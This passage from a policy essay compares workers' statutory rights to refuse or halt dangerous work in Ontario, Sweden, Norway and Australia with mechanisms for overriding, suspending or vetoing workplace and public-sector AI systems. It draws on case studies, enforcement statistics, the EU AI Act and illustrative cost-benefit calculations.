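*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing", where an organisation uses participation to make a system look more acceptable. It points out that people already take part in machine learning as workers, often without recognition. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) summarises the earlier paper's concern about people who become data points in training sets and get little or nothing back. A company could call a system built from such data participatory even though the people whose data it used had no say in any decision about it.

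Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, likewise distinguish inclusion from participation, since a person can belong to a group without voting, writing or acting. They also warn that companies may co-opt participatory work.

Critics believe token participation does harm in three ways. It lends legitimacy to a decision, because an agency that held meetings can tell later objectors that the community was consulted. It also wears people out. Arnstein describes residents in Providence, Rhode Island, who were attending three to five meetings a week, one of which included an hour on where to put six playgrounds. Finally, it can draw effort away from methods that might work better.

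Workplace safety offers an example of this last effect. *Joint Committees* (Egarian, 1990) describes more than 200 joint safety committees for New York State's public employees, which had purely advisory powers. The committees found hazards, but local managers referred the expensive ones to a state office that disliked spending money. An industrial hygienist who had worked for the union thought it had neglected its own campaigns in favour of the committees. In Ontario, the inspectors' union claimed that the government had cut the number of inspectors and sent disputes back to committees that could not issue orders. Egarian worked for a union and was arguing for union action, so other observers might have judged the committees more favourably.

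Whether a powerless panel does more harm than good depends largely on how much outside pressure it displaces. Let $V$ be the value of correcting a bad objective, $p$ the amount by which the panel's advice raises the chance of a correction, $q$ the amount by which the panel's existence lowers the chance that courts, journalists or campaigners force one, and $c$ the cost of the members' time. The panel makes people worse off on average if

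$pV < qV + c$.

Suppose $V$ is 100, $c$ is 4 and $p$ is 10 percentage points. If the panel reduces the chance of an outside correction from 30 to 20 per cent, people lose 4 on average. If it reduces the chance only to 27 per cent, they gain 3. The critics therefore need evidence that $q$ is large, but they offer mostly theory and individual histories. The temporary fall in job satisfaction at the worse-managed Bangladeshi factories gives some firmer support for the claim about morale.

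### Advice without power and the cost of a veto

An adviser without power can still help officials who share the same aim, as a safety representative does by reporting a missing machine guard. Denver's planners wanted to help the residents but had misunderstood the local shops. Amsterdam's developers wanted to avoid discrimination and could remove age from the model without giving up the project. But the same Participation Council failed when its advice conflicted with what the city wanted.

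Written advice can also help other people later. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, kept its papers on Smart Check and showed them to journalists. Politicians, courts and voters can use such a record against officials who ignored a warning, as long as it includes the full warning.

A veto would keep affected people from being ignored, but it could also block systems that benefit others. Allegheny County's score affects both the parents whom callers accuse and children who may be in danger, so a veto for the parents might block a tool that protected the children. Arnstein lists further objections to community control, including that it can cost more, split up public services and give power to opportunists. Arnstein thinks these objections deserve serious attention, as does the reply that residents had already tried everything else.

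In Amsterdam, a veto in March 2022 would have spared the applicants in the pilot and saved part of the roughly €500,000 the city spent. It would also have stopped a model that the city expected to save up to 125 people from debt collection. The pilot gave little support for that expectation, but nobody could have known this in advance. Rejecting the model also did not make the existing process fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who its own tests had found were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said that the Participation Council had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

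Philadelphia's residents won more than an advisory role but less than full control. After they threatened to protest against the city's application for Model Cities money, officials accepted their rewritten section on participation word for word. The residents' organisation received five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. Oakland's volunteers had nothing comparable. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them residents had forced the city to negotiate.

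Under the Philadelphia agreement, officials could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The council could still reject the plan. Requiring agreement gives officials a strong reason to answer objections, but it also favours the existing process. If the two sides cannot agree on a new AI system, that process continues, along with any unfairness in it.

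## The right to stop work and the right to stop an AI system

A veto applies before a system starts. Once the system is running, somebody may need to stop it within minutes, before anyone has agreed on what is wrong. Many countries give workers some power to stop dangerous work. In Ontario, a worker may refuse a dangerous task. In Sweden and Norway, a safety representative may halt work for everyone it endangers. In Australia, a trained representative may issue a formal notice that requires somebody, usually the employer, to fix a breach of safety law.

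| Power | Who may use it | What they must believe | Who reviews it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Ontario) | Most workers | The work is likely to endanger them or another worker | The employer, then a government inspector | Ban on reprisals |
| Halt (Sweden, Norway) | A safety representative | There is immediate danger to life or health, which in Sweden must also be serious | The labour inspectorate | No liability for the employer's losses |
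| Notice (Australia) | A trained safety representative | Someone is breaking safety law, on reasonable grounds | An inspector, on request | Ban on discrimination against representatives |

### Refusals, halts and notices

WSPS's *Work refusals*, a guide for Ontario employers, lists the grounds for refusing work, including equipment, the state of the workplace, violence and breaches of safety law. According to the Ontario Ministry of Labour, the worker first tells a supervisor and stays somewhere safe while the employer investigates with a safety representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job is dangerous, they can continue to refuse, and a ministry inspector then investigates.

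Inspectors can be wrong to reject a work refusal. KPMG's *OLRB clarifies rules around refusing unsafe work* (2024) describes three Ontario teachers who refused to work because they did not feel safe near a student. An inspector found no basis for their refusals, but their union appealed and the labour board upheld two of the three. The ministry had relied heavily on the teachers' initial failure to explain why the work was unsafe. Someone who distrusts a piece of software may find the danger even harder to explain.

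A Swedish safety representative can stop work on behalf of other people, including hired workers. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* sets out the procedure. The representative tells the employer about the stop, orally or in writing. If the employer agrees that there is a serious and immediate danger, work resumes when the representative accepts that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the same day or the next and either prohibits the work or lets it restart. Both sides can appeal to a court.

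Norway's rule is narrower in that safety representatives may halt work only if they cannot avert the danger by other means, and only as far as necessary (Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*). The rule also exempts them from liability for the employer's losses. The Swedish union Pappers quotes a similar protection in Swedish law on its form for recording a stop, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024).

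In Australia, a trained safety representative can issue a provisional improvement notice even when there is no immediate danger. SafeWork NSW's *Provisional Improvement Notices (PINs)* defines the notice as a written direction from a representative who reasonably believes that a business is breaking safety law. WorkSafe Victoria's *Provisional improvement notices and direction to cease work* adds that the representative must first consult the person responsible, and that Victoria has a separate power to order people to stop work. Comcare's *Regulatory guide* explains that the recipient can ask an inspector to review the notice. In Victoria, the inspector must confirm, modify or cancel it and give reasons, according to the law as published on the legal database AustLII. Ignoring a notice can be an offence, and Hazards' *Provisional improvement notices* reports that Victoria's education department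 was successfully prosecuted for doing so.

### How often people use these powers

Swedish employers seldom contest a stop. The Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) handled 112 contested stops in 2025, up from 76 the year before. Threats, violence and the indoor environment were the most common reasons. Sweden has roughly 96,000 local safety representatives, according to the authority's 2024 report on recruiting more of them, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud*, so there was about one contested stop for every 860 representatives in 2025.

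The authority carried out only 51 inspections after these stops. In many other cases it got the two sides to find a solution themselves and made no ruling. Its annual report does not give the share of stops it upheld. That share would understate how often representatives are right, because an employer who accepts a stop does not need to call the authority.

Figures from Ontario at the start of the pandemic look much worse for workers. Canadian HR Reporter reported that Ontario's labour ministry received 266 notices of work refusals from March to May 2020 and had upheld only one related to COVID-19. The ministry said a refusal must concern a danger in current conditions, and it treats other cases as complaints. It also issued 23 stop-work orders related to the virus, so some workers may have been right about a hazard without meeting the test for a refusal.

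Inspectors seem to stop work far more often than workers refuse it. In Manitoba, inspectors issued 346 stop-work orders between April 2024 and mid-January 2025, while workers reported 10 refusals, according to Manitoba Workplace Safety and Health's *Workplace Enforcement Activity*. It also lists 43 alleged reprisals, but the figures do not show whether any followed a refusal.

Australian representatives use notices sparingly too. *How Provisional Improvement Notices Influence Employee Voice and Silence* (2023) cites union surveys where a quarter of representatives had issued a notice. Of those who had, 75 per cent in one survey and 90 per cent in another found it effective. They may have saved their notices for cases they expected to win.

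Representatives interviewed for the same study had very different reasons for not using a notice, which a count of notices would not show. At an online retail warehouse with about sixty staff, managers dealt with hazards promptly, so the representative did not expect to need a notice, but felt more confident about raising problems because of the power to issue one. At a market research firm that employed casual staff and was short of money, the representative thought a notice would achieve nothing. A representative in a government department knew how to write a notice and had colleagues suffering from stress and burnout, but feared subtle harassment and missed opportunities.

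### Reprisals and the reluctance to stop

Fear of reprisals is reasonable. OHS Insider (2025) describes a Canadian food plant that fired the worker co-chair of its safety committee, alleging that the worker had incited a work refusal with false claims about contaminated water. An arbitrator found that the worker had made a narrower claim about two crossed water lines, and ordered the company to reinstate the worker.

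Employers can also obstruct representatives without dismissing anyone. Swedish law forbids this (*Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act*). Yet Naturvetarna (2026), a Swedish union, reports winning damages for representatives whose employer involved them too late and kept documents from them. One had felt hindered for more than five years.

Such stories may discourage people from taking the role at all. In focus groups for the Swedish recruitment report, union participants mentioned insecure jobs and fear of falling out with managers and colleagues. Employers' participants also cited potential conflict. White (2025), in *Independent Review of Employee Representatives*, heard similar concerns in Victoria, along with calls for stronger rules against discrimination. White also heard allegations that some people misuse safety powers in industrial disputes, but found it hard to judge the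 scale of the problem from the available enforcement data.

### When stopping pays

Suppose an accident would cost everyone involved a total of £500,000, and stopping the job to check costs £10,000. If a stop is certain to prevent the accident, it pays whenever the probability of an accident, $p$, satisfies

$500{,}000\,p > 10{,}000$,

which means $p$ is above 2 per cent.

The worker on the spot faces different costs. Suppose the worker would personally lose £50,000 in the accident and expects reprisals for stopping work to cost £5,000. A worker who considers only these amounts stops when $50{,}000\,p > 5{,}000$, or when the chance of an accident is above 10 per cent. The worker therefore carries on when the chance is between 2 and 10 per cent, although stopping would save money overall.

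The £5,000 could come from a one-in-four chance of losing £20,000 in pay. If the worker could count on an arbitrator to restore four-fifths of any lost pay, the expected loss would fall to £1,000.

| Expected cost of reprisals | Worker stops above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 10% | Dangers of 2–10% go unstopped |
| £2,500 | 5% | Dangers of 2–5% go unstopped |
| £1,000 | 2% | The worker stops when it pays overall |
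| £0 | 0% | Needless stops for dangers below 2% |

Complete protection therefore goes slightly too far in this example, because a worker who bears none of the cost of a stop has no reason to tolerate even a tiny risk. But with these figures, a missed stop wastes almost three times as much as a needless one. Failing to stop at a 6 per cent risk saves £10,000 but causes an expected loss of £30,000, so it wastes £20,000. A needless stop at a 0.5 per cent risk costs £10,000 and avoids an expected loss of £2,500, so it wastes £7,500.

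Employers have a distorted view of the risk too. An employer that bears the full cost of a stop but only £100,000 of the cost of an accident will prefer to keep working until the risk reaches 10 per cent. This is a good reason to have an outside inspector settle disputes. A fast inspector also makes stops cheaper. If the £10,000 covers two days of lost production and the inspector decides within half a day, the stop costs £2,500 and is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.5 per cent.

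These calculations assume that a stop is a single dramatic decision, but often it isn't. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of fieldwork at a water company, part of it with six repair crews. The crews frequently stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found this easy when they could think of it as finding the best way to finish the job, and they did not regard it as a safety decision.

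The crews sometimes considered stopping because of written procedures but rarely did so. If one crew could not follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so handing over the job would not make anyone safer. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) likewise concludes from ten focus groups in the gas industry that whether workers stop depends on circumstances as well as on their willingness. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving workers other ways to complete a job, ones they can arrange themselves. For workers who take instructions from software, that could mean a manual mode they can switch to without asking a manager.

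### Overriding a recommendation and suspending a system

A doctor who rejects an incorrect dose recommended by an AI system overrides only that decision, and the system will recommend the same dose for the next similar patient. To protect patients whose doctors do not notice the error, somebody has to suspend the system, or at least its dosing function.

Employees may not use even a clear right to override an AI system if they fear being blamed for it. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one would do a patient equal harm. A nurse should then override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. But if the hospital blames the nurse four times as much for a mistaken override as for following bad advice, a nurse who wants to avoid blame will override only when $p > 4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the recommendation is wrong. This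 requires $p$ to be above 80 per cent. The agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions supports human intervention only "as appropriate". It contains no procedure for halting a system and no specific protection for an employee who overrides one.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse an output, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities. The oversight duties for algorithmic management do not take effect until December 2027.

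Under the AI Act, the employer decides who can stop an AI system. Warehouse pickers can complain to a regulator, but the Act doesn't let them or their safety representative suspend the system. Unlike the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal and discipline for overriding automated decisions. The directive also requires a platform to act if its own evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or that the system's decisions have infringed workers' rights. The platform must then take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ceasing to use it.

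Older safety laws might already cover some AI systems. Ontario's right of refusal covers any "equipment, device or thing" that a worker uses, so a picker could plausibly refuse a dangerous instruction from a headset. A Swedish representative could halt the lifting if it posed an immediate and serious danger. For slower harms, the representative would have to ask the Swedish Work Environment Authority to act. The authority's *Request for action on working conditions and working hours* excludes requests about business strategy and personnel policy, and an employer could argue that a speed target falls under one of these. Victoria's notices may suit such cases better because they can enforce the state's 2025 regulations on psychological health. However, White heard that some platform workers do not count as employees under Victoria's safety law.

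Aloisi and De Stefano propose that the planned Quality Jobs Act include enforceable rights to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. That duty may have little effect if only the employer decides whether a system is harmful and the employer bears little of the harm. Legislators could borrow from Sweden and let a representative suspend the disputed function until an inspector rules on it. The inspector would need access to the system and enough technical knowledge to decide within a day or two, which would be difficult for a labour inspectorate.

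### Turning a stop into a constraint

Suppose a delivery app sends couriers over a bridge because that route saves three minutes. One icy morning, a safety representative halts deliveries over the bridge. The ice melts by noon and work resumes. Nobody has changed the app, so it will send couriers over the bridge the next time the bridge freezes.

The stop has shown that the app's target includes minutes but not ice. To use that information, the company has to record the stop, find out why the app chose the route, and decide whether to add a constraint such as "no routes over this bridge below 1°C". It can then test the new rule on last winter's deliveries to see how many the rule would have delayed. The company should tell the representative what it changed, or why it changed nothing.

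The Pappers form would be a reasonable starting point for such a record. It has spaces for the danger, the likely consequences of continuing, management's view and any proposed remedy. For an AI system, the company would also need to save the version in use, the data the system received and the instruction it gave the courier, since an update could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

Overrides are more informative when someone counts them. If dispatchers override the app 200 times in a month and 120 of those concern the bridge, a missing constraint is a likely explanation. The other 80 may have unrelated causes, such as a broken sensor, a badly set threshold or a dispatcher's mistake. Adding a rule after every override would soon leave the app with few usable routes.

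The review also has to deal with the hazard itself. Australian representatives and businesses have complained that inspectors could cancel a notice on technical grounds without solving the underlying problem. *How Provisional Improvement Notices Influence Employee Voice and Silence* reports that a review of the national law recommended making inspectors address the problem even when they cancel the notice. An AI developer could follow the same principle, because the representative might have been wrong to call the danger immediate and still have found a fault in the routing.

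Some notices have already challenged how employers organise work. New Zealand has similar notices, and the list *Health Sector Provisional Improvement Notice Reviews Last Five Years* includes complaints there about unsafe staffing in an emergency department and understaffing that caused burnout. A hospital could give its scheduling software a minimum staffing level as a constraint. The list shows that representatives tried to obtain such limits, but not how often they succeeded.

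### Slow harms, fast decisions and essential services

A stop right is poorly suited to harm that builds up across many cases. In the earlier call-centre example, software wrongly marked down calls by workers with one accent twice as often as everyone else's. No single score put anyone in immediate danger, so a representative would have had no obvious moment to stop the system.

The employer and the representatives could instead agree in advance to suspend the scoring if its error rate for one group reaches twice the rate for the others. They would have to measure this across many workers' calls, since one worker's record could reach that threshold by chance. The software would go on penalising people until there was enough evidence.

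Other decisions happen too quickly for anyone to intervene. Suppose software screens 600 rental applications a minute and an overseer notices a fault after ten minutes. By then, 6,000 people have had a decision. If the company had tried the new version on 1 per cent of applicants first, the fault would have affected only 60 people in that time, although it might also have taken longer to notice. The company could also hold rejections for a day before sending them, so that an overseer who stopped the system could still stop the faulty rejections from going out. These safeguards have to be in the specification from the start, because stopping the system doesn't reverse decisions that have already taken effect.

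Stopping can also hurt people who depend on the service. In Ontario, some workers have only a limited right to refuse unsafe work because a refusal would directly endanger somebody else. The same problem would arise with software that dispatches ambulances. Suppose a fault in the software could cause £500,000 of harm, and switching it off costs £10,000 in staff time plus £100,000 of expected harm to patients who wait longer. Stopping is worthwhile only if the fault has more than a 22 per cent chance of causing that harm. If trained dispatchers can take over and reduce the expected harm from waiting to £10,000, the threshold falls to 4 per cent.

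Norway's rule against halting more work than necessary would help here too. If the software misjudges only one type of emergency, the dispatchers could handle those calls themselves and leave the rest to the software. But they would need regular practice at dispatching without it, and every practice session might make some patients wait longer.
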